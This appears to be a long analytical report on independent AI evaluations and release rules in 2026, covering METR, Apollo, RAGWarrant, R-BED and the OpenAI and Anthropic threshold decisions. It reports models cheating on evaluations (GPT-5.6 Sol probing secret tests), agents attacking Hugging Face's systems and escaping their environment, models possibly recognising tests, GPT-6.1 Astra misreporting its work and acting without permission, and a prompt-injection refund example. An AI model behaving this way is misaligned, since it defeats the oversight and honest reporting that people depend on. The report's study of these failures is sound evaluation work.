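METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have six members each. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and methods built on decades of experience. He thinks six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with all the reports and test results a laboratory produces.

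Suppose a team of six spends four months doing nothing but reading records of what a model did, with each person reading 50 a day. Over 85 working days, they would read 25,500 records. If they chose the records at random and found no subversion, they could say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 3/25,500 of all records, or about one in 8,500. A collection of ten million records could still contain almost 1,200 cases. If the readers recognise only half the cases they see, the limit doubles.

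A small team can therefore rule out common misbehaviour only if it has a random sample from the full set of records, and even then it cannot rule out rare misbehaviour. It can find more problems by looking where they are likely. Two researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August and found several new vulnerabilities. One such discovery shows that a system has a fault, but even a long search that finds nothing is weak evidence that it has none.

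AI systems can help a team analyse more material, but the analysis may be less reliable. The three investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

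The investigators also depended on OpenAI for more time. According to Mother Jones, they had only two days on site until OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Without those invitations, they would have had to publish what they knew after two days or publish nothing.

Follow-up matters even more once a company has promised to fix a problem. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published their summary in October. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment of the monitoring system, which could be used to check the patches. Apollo's four months could end before OpenAI acts on the findings.

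METR's access used to be even less secure. In an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or commitments of access. The new agreements are more formal, but the companies still decide whether to renew them.

### Why independent evaluators can still use a compromised test

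These conditions concern institutional independence. An evaluator could meet them all and still get a misleading result if the developer had trained the model on the test or if the model recognised it.

A collaboration between Apollo and OpenAI shows the difficulty. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the two organisations tested models for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

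The improvement may be smaller than it appears, because the trained models may have become better at noticing that they were being tested, as OpenAI acknowledges. Changing who funds the evaluator would not solve this problem, and neither would new questions if the model still recognises them as a test. Evidence from ordinary use is less exposed to the problem, which makes Apollo's examination of OpenAI's internal use especially valuable.

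Inside access can help an evaluator check whether a test is still statistically independent. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, says that only training data and evaluation logs can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. An outsider who sees only the model's answers can't distinguish a cooperative model from one trained to do well on the test.

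The same access can also destroy statistical independence. Goodfire looks for faults during training so that OpenAI can correct them. Suppose a model has ten faults and Goodfire's tools can detect six. Once OpenAI has repaired those six, the tools detect no more, although four remain. That result is no longer good evidence that the model is safe, because OpenAI used the same tools to decide what to repair. A final check would need different methods whose results had not guided the training.

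METR's team at Anthropic works on company laptops beside the people whose models it assesses. If the team discusses its planned tests with them, they may prepare for those tests without meaning to cheat. The evaluators therefore need to learn a great deal from staff while telling them little about upcoming tests, which is difficult when both groups are supposed to treat one another as colleagues.

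### When access reduces distance

Long cooperation can also leave evaluators judging their own work. Apollo helped develop the 2025 training method and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. If OpenAI used that method on the models being assessed, Apollo would partly be evaluating its own work. The same would be true of METR if it reassessed a monitoring system that OpenAI had repaired on METR's advice. In both cases, the evaluators' earlier involvement makes them more competent but also gives them a reason to hope for a good result.

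One remedy is to separate the people who advise a company from those who judge it. METR already keeps the work of its six-person embedded team from the rest of the organisation, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents most of METR from checking the team's conclusions. Rotating the team's members would bring in people with fewer ties to Anthropic, but each newcomer would have to learn how the company works, which would take up much of such a small team's time.

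## Proposed rules for moving from a test result to a release decision

Even when the evaluator is independent, someone still has to decide what kind of release, if any, a test result justifies. AI companies have their own procedures for this, and in 2026 several researchers proposed general rules. The United States has had comparable rules for weapons since 1989.

### The weapons-testing precedent

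The US Department of Defense builds a new weapon in small numbers before it starts full production. The law on this step is section 4171 in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. GovInfo also has the legal definition of the early stage, "low-rate initial production", which is the minimum needed to supply weapons for testing, set up a production line and allow an orderly increase. For a major weapon, the normal sequence is as follows:

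1. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plan in writing, including its funding.
2. Testers try out the weapon. An assessment based only on computer models, simulations or design documents does not count.
3. The Director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. The Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress receive the report. The Secretary can attach comments, but Congress must get the Director's original text.
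5. Only then can the Department make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production.

The "milestone decision authority", not the Director, decides whether a programme moves to its next stage. The *Legislation* page on the website of the Director's office (DOT&E) lists a separate section of the law for this official. Section 4171 does not require a favourable report, so the Department can start full production of a weapon that the Director considers unsuitable, but Congress will already have the Director's opinion.

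The law also limits the manufacturer's influence on the test. The manufacturer's employees can't take part, except in roles they would also have in combat, and a contractor that helped develop the weapon can't help set the criteria for judging it. The money for the test comes from the weapon's budget, which could tempt a programme to underfund the test, but the Director has to approve the funding first.

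By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their outside evaluators and can release a model before the evaluators report. The weapons law has a similar gap, because the Department can decide to use a weapon early and receive the report "as soon as practicable" afterwards.

### RAGWarrant's four outcomes

*RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026) presents open-source software that separates measurement from release in a much smaller setting. It governs changes to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up documents and use a language model to answer questions from them. Developers often change these systems to save money or time, for example by fetching fewer documents, but the answers may get worse.

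RAGWarrant compares each candidate with the current version. It first applies hard gates, which are conditions that no gain elsewhere can offset. A candidate cannot make up for leaked test data, a security failure or a missing quality measurement by being cheap. If it clears these gates, it also has to meet two statistical conditions:

- lower limit of the change in quality ≥ −δ
- upper limit of the change in cost, or of the change in response time, < 0

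The limits are the ends of a confidence interval. Before the test, the developer fixes δ, the largest loss of quality it will accept. The condition on quality is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a cheaper or gentler treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one.

If the developer accepts a quality loss of up to 2 points and the candidate is clearly cheaper, the release decision depends on the measured change in quality and its uncertainty.

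| Measured change in quality | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 ± 1.2 | −1.7 to +0.7 | Promote, if the hard gates are also clear |
| −0.5 ± 2.0 | −2.5 to +1.5 | Inconclusive |
| −3.5 ± 1.2 | −4.7 to −2.3 | Reject |
| No valid measurement, because test data leaked | None | Block |

The same change of −0.5 passes in the first row but not in the second, because the wider interval includes losses of more than 2 points. That interval also includes improvements, so the result does not show that the candidate is worse either. If the measured change stays at −0.5, the candidate needs an interval of ±1.5 to pass, which takes about 1.8 times as many test cases. The developer should fix the new number of cases in advance, since adding cases until the candidate passes makes it more likely to pass by chance.

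A change can pass even if it lowers quality. In the first row, the best estimate is a loss of half a point. If a developer promotes ten successive changes like this and each really lowers quality by half a point, the system ends up 5 points worse, although no single change exceeded the 2-point limit. Also comparing every candidate with the original version would reveal this decline, and a similar comparison avoided most of the damage in Dutta and colleagues' experiments with self-training models.

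Under the rule as written, a developer also cannot promote a change that improves the answers but saves neither money nor time. Promoting such a change would require a different condition.

### Evidence levels and claim ceilings

RAGWarrant assigns every test run to an evidence class. Each class has a claim ceiling, the strongest statement that this kind of evidence can support, and developers may not claim more than the ceiling allows.

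| Evidence class | Strongest claim | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run on sample files | The software works | One version is better than another |
| Development test | The candidate looks promising | A confirmed result |
| Reanalysis of stored results | A comparison derived from those results | An independent replication |
| Public confirmatory test | A held-out result on this collection of questions | The same result everywhere |
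| Local test of generated answers | A limited result for one fixed model | Approval by human judges |
| Blinded human evaluation | Human judges reached this result | Good results in real use |
| Run on a commercial platform | The benchmark ran on that platform | Certification by its vendor |
| Monitored real use | Evidence for this environment | A general guarantee of safety |

The classes clarify the difference between a test that guides development and one that certifies the chosen model. A development test can guide development well, but the developer has already used it to choose the candidate, so it can't also certify that choice.

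Suppose twenty candidates each lower quality by slightly more than the 2 points allowed. With 95% confidence intervals, each has about a 2.5% chance of passing the quality condition by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A developer who tests all twenty, picks one that passed and calls its result "confirmatory" is therefore understating the risk of error, reporting 2.5% when it was about 40%. If the developer then tests the chosen candidate on fresh data, with the candidate and the rule fixed beforehand, its chance of passing by luck is again only about 2.5%.

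Krueger and colleagues saw a development result fail in this way. Their rule for predicting which changes would damage quality passed its checks on all four parts of the validation data. It failed the quality condition on three of four held-out data sets, so they did not promote it.

They also found that one of their early results was much less certain than it looked. Their optimizer, RAG Compass, had beaten a rival by 0.0488 on a dataset with 49,850 rows, with a confidence interval of zero width. When they rebuilt the data row by row, they found the same overall difference copied into every row, so the interval did not measure how the result varied between questions. They kept the result on record but downgraded it to inconclusive.

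### What RAGWarrant achieved in its own tests

The clearest test used the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. The candidate made about two fewer retrieval calls per question and cost less, but its quality score on 249 held-out questions fell by 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers often set the acceptable loss at 0.01. RAGWarrant withheld promotion, although the change would have counted as a success on cost alone. Krueger and colleagues list the result as "blocked", but by their own definitions a confirmed loss of quality is a rejection. The error matters because "blocked" implies that the candidate still needs a valid test, when it has already had one.

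The evidence that RAGWarrant helps is weaker. On two held-out sets of 331 and 571 questions, it chose the same configuration as a simple rule that picks the highest quality score. In a reanalysis of 571 stored results from CRAG, another RAG benchmark, it found a cheaper configuration that lost only 0.005 in quality. A test with newly generated answers also showed a cost saving at first, but it had only 12 questions, and three repeats did not reproduce the saving.

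In another test, Krueger and colleagues ran several selection rules on a prepared set of cases. Rules based only on cost or speed allowed a loss of quality in 25% of cases. RAGWarrant's rules never did, but they blocked promotion in 66% of cases. The researchers caution that these rates do not describe real releases, and they have not measured how many promotions were blocked by mistake.

RAGWarrant is an independent project by three people, still at the release-candidate stage. They have not used human judges or tested the software in production, and they do not claim that it is ready for production or that it finds better configurations than other tools. Their results show that the software can reject a tempting but harmful change, but they do not show that using it leads to better releases overall.

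### R-BED's three records

A system can give good answers and still be dangerous if it can also spend money or delete files. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, therefore applies release rules to the whole configured system, including its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. R-BED, short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, keeps three separate records:

- **The test result** contains the counts, the uncertainty and the logs.
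- **The evidence assessment** gives each claim about the system a status: supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable.
- **The deployment decision** is to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, repair or stop. It names the person who made it and has an expiry date.

In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) show why the test result should be separate from the decision. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised trial, records when doctors overrule it and watches for changes in its performance. The other has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can defend keeping the model in use, but the second can't tell whether the model improved care. Srivastava and Sah propose that each organisation decide beforehand how much confidence a decision requires,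 and require more where mistakes could hurt people. They list several established ways to estimate that confidence, such as Bayesian statistics and structured expert judgement, and leave the choice to the organisation.

R-BED also grades how far the evaluator is from the people who build or run the system:

| Level | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or runs the system |
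| I1 | Another team that reports to the same managers |
| I2 | An independent department with its own reporting line |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the result |

If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, evidence from level I0 alone is not enough, and the person who approves deployment can't be the evaluator or the business owner. An evaluator at I3 can still run a bad test, so a high level does not guarantee a correct result.

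Srivastava gives an invented example of a customer-service agent that can pay refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, an instruction hidden in a document made the agent request a refund above its limit. This refutes the claim that such instructions can't override the refund policy. In another test, the team forced 25 oversized requests, and none led to a payment. However, 25 attempts can't rule out a failure rate as high as 13.7%, which is above the 10% maximum the team had set. The claim that the payment system stops such requests is therefore unresolved.

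The team then adds a separate check on the payment server, and an independent reviewer repeats the test. None of 60 attempts succeeds, which puts the upper limit at 6.0% and supports the claim. R-BED still does not allow full deployment, because the company has banned all unauthorised refunds and has no evidence from realistic use that the ban holds. R-BED does allow a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, with human approval of refunds. The small share alone would not justify the pilot, because it only limits the number of accidents, and the server check is still needed to prevent each one.

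Srivastava's figures also show why a developer should choose the statistical method, as well as the threshold, before testing. R-BED's table of sample sizes uses a one-sided limit, which requires 29 attempts without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 10%. The refund example uses a two-sided interval, which requires 36. After 30 attempts without a failure, a developer who had not chosen a method in advance could use the one-sided limit to support a claim that the two-sided interval would not.

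### When evidence expires

In R-BED, each piece of evidence has a review date and a list of the components it depends on. A change to a component affects only the evidence that depends on that component. For evidence that depends critically on the model, a small fix requires a review, a minor update requires a new test, and a major update invalidates the evidence. An approval can't outlast the evidence behind it, and when that evidence becomes invalid, the person responsible must review the approval.

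This is more practical than repeating every test after every change, but R-BED has no rule for many small changes that add up to a large one. A team could rewrite an agent's instructions through fifty minor edits without any of them triggering a new test. Srivastava leaves it to each organisation to limit the total.

Nobody has yet shown that R-BED improves decisions. Srivastava, an independent researcher, lists seven hypotheses to test, such as whether reviewers agree on the status of the same evidence and whether the rules block bad decisions without blocking many good ones. No one has carried out the proposed studies. The refund example shows that the rules can produce a decision, but its numbers are invented.

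### Whether the company releases what it tested

A good result is of little use if the company tested a different system from the one it releases. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, sets four continuity conditions for moving an AI system into use:

- **Same artifact.** The software package that passed the tests is the one the company deploys.
- **Same behaviour.** The model version, instructions, tools, document search and settings also match.
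- **Matching evidence.** The test results come from this version and not from an earlier one.
- **Valid authorization.** A person with the right to approve the release approved this version, for this use, in the right order relative to the evidence.

Two public leaderboard entries show how a system can fail the conditions on artifact and behaviour. Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena was not the model the public could download, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it. A company that tests one set-up and releases another therefore can't rely on the score, even if the model is the same. Some settings have to differ between testing and real use, so Azarang requires developers to declare in advance which parts must stay the same.

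A version number is weak evidence of a match, because someone can change the contents without changing the number. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents, is stronger evidence because in practice any change to the contents produces a different hash. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 software delivery and AI platforms and found none that records a hash of an AI system's full configuration by default. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 record fixed version numbers by default. A developer who wants to check the condition on behaviour properly therefore has to build part of the record-keeping.

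In the case that prompted the study, an automated pipeline approved a release even though the field identifying the tested system was empty in all 14 evidence records. The fault went unnoticed until someone examined the records with an outside tool.

### Missing evidence

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, propose never counting missing evidence as a pass, a rule that would have stopped this release. If a test produced no result, or an AI grader returned an answer in the wrong format, their software, which an Italian consultancy uses to assess RAG systems, flags the system for human review or marks it as impossible to evaluate. Recording the missing score as zero would also be wrong, because readers couldn't tell a terrible result from a broken test.

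The rule also affects how researchers report totals. Azarang looked at 15 public software projects that had adopted tools for linking each release to a verified build. The link was complete in five projects and incomplete in two, and the public records were insufficient to tell in the other eight. Leaving out the unclear cases would give a success rate of 71%. Of all 15 projects, 33% had a confirmed link, and the true share could be anywhere from 33% to 87%.

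A record can also exist without providing the information needed. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested this with 64 artificial cases in which an investigator needs to know, for example, who authorised an agent's action and under which policy. Checking only whether activity logs existed led to claims that were too strong in 75% of cases. Zeloni and colleagues found a similar problem with AI graders. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano returned 1,200 correctly formatted judgements on whether answers stuck to their sources, but given one faithful and one unfaithful answer, it would rate the faithful one higher only about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A complete, correctly formatted record is therefore only the minimum, and someone has to check that the grader works on the kind of material being graded.

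### What each step should require

Together, these proposals suggest a complete path from development to release, though none sets one out on its own. Each step allows a broader claim or exposes more people to the model, so it should require more than a higher score.

| Step | Fresh data | Fixed beforehand | Evaluator | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From development to a confirmatory test | Cases that influenced no earlier choice | Candidate, baseline, accepted loss and statistical method | A team that did not build the candidate | A named person accepts or rejects the claim |
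| From a confirmatory test to a pilot | Tests of the complete system, including forced failures | Maximum failure rates and reasons to stop | An independent department | A named person approves a set group of users and an end date |
| From a pilot to general release | Results from real use | Results that would extend, end or widen the pilot | An outside party if serious harm is possible | A named person other than the evaluator and the product's owner approves release, with an expiry date |

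The four requirements solve different problems. Fresh data remove the bias from choosing a model that scored well by luck, and criteria fixed before the test stop the developer from changing the threshold after seeing the score. A more independent evaluator has less reason to overlook a bad result, and a named decision-maker has to answer for the release decision. A company that strengthens only one still has the other three problems. An outside evaluator, for instance, can't make up for a threshold that the company chose after the test.

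### Costs, delays and false refusals

Strict rules need a lot of evidence. Zeloni and colleagues simulated how often their gate would promote a new version that was 5 points worse than the old one, equal to it, or 5 points better. They compared it with a simple rule that promotes any version whose measured pass rate is at most 3 points below the old one's. The table shows the share of versions that each rule promoted.

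| Test cases | Rule | 5 points worse | Unchanged | 5 points better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Simple rule | 41.8% | 59.7% | 76.7% |
| 20 | AGO, stricter setting | 33.0% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| 200 | Simple rule | 29.3% | 82.1% | 99.8% |
| 200 | AGO, stricter setting | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

Even with 200 cases, AGO's gate promoted more than a fifth of the worse versions. It promotes a version unless the estimated probability of a loss greater than 3 points reaches 40%, so weak evidence often favours the candidate. In a milder setting, with a 50% cut-off, it sometimes promoted more of the worse versions than the simple rule did.

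RAGWarrant's quality condition puts the burden of proof on the candidate instead. With 200 cases and the same 3-point margin, a rough calculation suggests that it would pass fewer than 1% of the worse versions, but only about 14% of the unchanged ones and 74% of the better ones. To pass 80% of unchanged versions, it would need about 2,000 cases for each version. Testing both versions on the same cases would usually reduce this number, because some of the luck in the choice of cases would cancel out.

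Neither gate is right for every use. A company that changes the layout of an internal search tool can accept an occasional bad update and reverse it the next day. It has much more reason to wait for strong evidence before giving an agent access to customers' bank accounts. Rejecting an update can also do harm, for example when it would have fixed a security fault. Krueger and colleagues warn that rejecting updates too often encourages teams to bypass the gate.

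The US Congress has already reduced prior testing for some defence programmes to speed them up. A law of December 2025, included in PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, sets up a faster route for some programmes, including new software programmes, and exempts them from completing the initial operational test. The Director keeps unrestricted access to the raw test data for the programmes the office oversees and evaluates them throughout their life, but can't require approval of a test plan in advance. Continuous evaluation suits software that changes every week, but it removes the guarantee of an independent report before the main decision. The Secretary of Defense has to report to Congress by December 2028 on how well the new route works.

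### Thresholds as new targets

A release rule can become a target just as a benchmark can. If a company accepts a loss of 2 points, its engineers can look for the cheapest version that loses no more than that. They can also try many versions until one passes, or describe a possible harm as minor so that the stricter rules don't apply. Srivastava tries to limit this last tactic by classifying a harm by how bad it would be if every safeguard failed, but people still have to make that judgement.

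Some precautions used for leaderboards also help here. The company can keep the confirmatory data sealed, limit the number of attempts and publish how many versions it tried. It can also have someone outside the product team set the margin and classify the possible harms. These measures make the rule harder to exploit, but they can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. Srivastava concedes that a system can satisfy all of R-BED's authorization rules and still be unsafe if the tests behind the record were poor.

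## Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: what the evidence decided

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contain the companies' rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Both companies compare a model's abilities with thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds describe what a model could do, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. They are not benchmark scores, so somebody has to judge whether a score means a model has crossed one.

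### Who gathers the evidence and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards before release if an ability is "High", meaning it makes an existing danger significantly worse. If it is "Critical", meaning it creates a new kind of danger, OpenAI also requires them during development.

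OpenAI's own teams test the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership makes the release decision and can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI added more reviews after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before employees can use a model for practical work and another before the public can use it. It says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" be involved in these determinations, so it is unclear whether the group is involved in all of them.

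Anthropic sets out its evidence in Risk Reports, which it writes itself and aims to have outside experts review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the reports to cover what the models can do, how they could cause harm and how well the safeguards work, and to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic still makes the release decision.

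### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's old policy paired each level of model ability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If the safeguards were not ready, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", a promise quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* and since removed from the policy.

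Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argues that one company cannot control the total risk. It says that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

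The argument has some force, but Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. The change also weakens the link between test results and decisions. Under the old rule, a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards led to a pause. Under the new one, the industry-wide recommendations call for "a strong argument" that the model will not cause a catastrophe, and people may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge such arguments.

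After dropping the promise, Anthropic still delayed the pretraining of new frontier models (the first and most general stage of training) by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incident, so the delay doesn't show what the company would do after a bad test result.

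If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework still requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three time horizons from one test

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different results, because the model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software.

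| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

For someone who works 40 hours a week, the first figure is about a day and a half and the last is almost seven weeks. None of the three ways of counting attempts in which the model cheated is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting these attempts as failures can make the horizon too short. Counting them as successes treats finding a bug in the test as equal to doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

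METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. Repeating the test would only have narrowed the interval around each figure. To settle the matter, METR would have had to repair the tasks so that the model couldn't cheat, or change the instructions, which it believes also affect how often models cheat.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

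This was a reasonable judgement, because the threshold is very high. It requires either an AI research scientist of superhuman ability or a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. Even a horizon of 270 hours on software tasks would not establish that a model had reached it. But the supporting evidence is weakened because the extra scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing, and because the trend is of little use for spotting a model that suddenly departs from it. METR also notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change any conclusions.

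METR found one reassuring sign in Sol's cheating. Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI detected the incidents and told METR about them, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI's next model misbehaved much less. METR had said that such a drop could make it more worried, because future models might have learned to avoid detection.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a restricted release

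The Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two alternative conditions. A model crosses it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also crosses it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI took less than four weeks to decide that Astra met this description:

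- **7 August.** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a Critical ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- **18 August.** In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
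- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements.
- **1 September.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical, the first the company had placed at that level, and announced a restricted release.

The August decision was a precautionary classification: OpenAI treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold before it knew whether it had. As a result, OpenAI had to monitor all uses of Astra with tools, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing power needed for that work.

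OpenAI reviewed its work on Astra case by case and let some of it continue under new controls, although a strict reading of the framework might have required it to stop all work until it had specified the safeguards. This is defensible because the company had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. But it had set the capability threshold in April 2025 and was still working out the matching safeguards after seeing Astra's results. A company in that position can be tempted to decide that whatever safeguards it can build in a few weeks are sufficient.

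#### How OpenAI established the ability

ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, contributed little to the final classification. Astra scored 100%, so the benchmark was saturated, and OpenAI also suspected contamination. OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on this set too, and used far less text.

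Both tests start from known flaws, but the threshold is mainly about unknown ones. Astra's actions beyond the benchmark gave more direct evidence. While working on the new set, it discovered two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system, again using flaws it had found itself.

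These are still only a few systems, and the threshold refers to "many", so OpenAI had to make a judgement. The evidence was strong for this purpose because a single working attack proves that a model can carry it out, whereas a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not give the model the right tools or enough time.

#### What OpenAI could establish about the safeguards

Showing that safeguards work is harder, because blocking one attempt proves very little. OpenAI needed to show that its safeguards would "robustly prevent" criminals from using Astra for such attacks. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time.

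Real attempts are not independent, and in addition to refusals, OpenAI uses separate classifiers to check users' requests and can investigate suspicious accounts. The refusal rate therefore does not measure how often the whole system fails, and it cannot show that the whole system is good enough. The comparison with Sol cannot show this either, because OpenAI had not classified Sol as Critical.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules on its own. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding computers instead of solving the task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around a safety check that had just blocked an action.

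Finding no attempts does not rule out rare ones. OpenAI had also focused on this behaviour in training, so the tests partly measured how well Astra had learned what OpenAI wanted to see. Astra may also have become better at recognising a test, a possibility METR had raised in June.

OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for release, but the Critical result delayed the release and led the company to restrict who could use the dangerous abilities. Only a small group of testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work at first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a more cautious model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

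### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release in late September. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told *The Wall Street Journal* that the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on internal alignment tests. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

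The decision rested on a comparison with the previous model. Such a comparison is easier to interpret than an absolute score. If the tests miss half of all deceptive answers, they should miss a similar share for both models, and the worse model will still score worse. The comparison can fail if one model is better at hiding its behaviour, but this would usually make a bad model look good, so a bad result is much harder to attribute to it.

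Altman described the cancellation as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons to hold back a product that misreports its own work, so the case doesn't show that safety concerns alone would have stopped the release. OpenAI was also already selling a better-behaved model that was less than a month old. But Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had the stronger model at the time, so waiting probably hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

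OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same underlying model and build future GPT-6 models from it. If it chooses among the new versions using the alignment tests that GPT-6.1 failed, that could weaken those tests, and OpenAI will need other tests to check the version it chooses.

GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved in the training pause of the same month, which followed an agent's escape to a public chatbot. The pause ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, but the agents may have missed others.

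### Claude Opus 5.5 and thresholds without a benchmark

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. For two of the policy's thresholds, benchmark results can establish little about a model of that generation.

The first concerns new chemical and biological weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists throughout the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic compares this with what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

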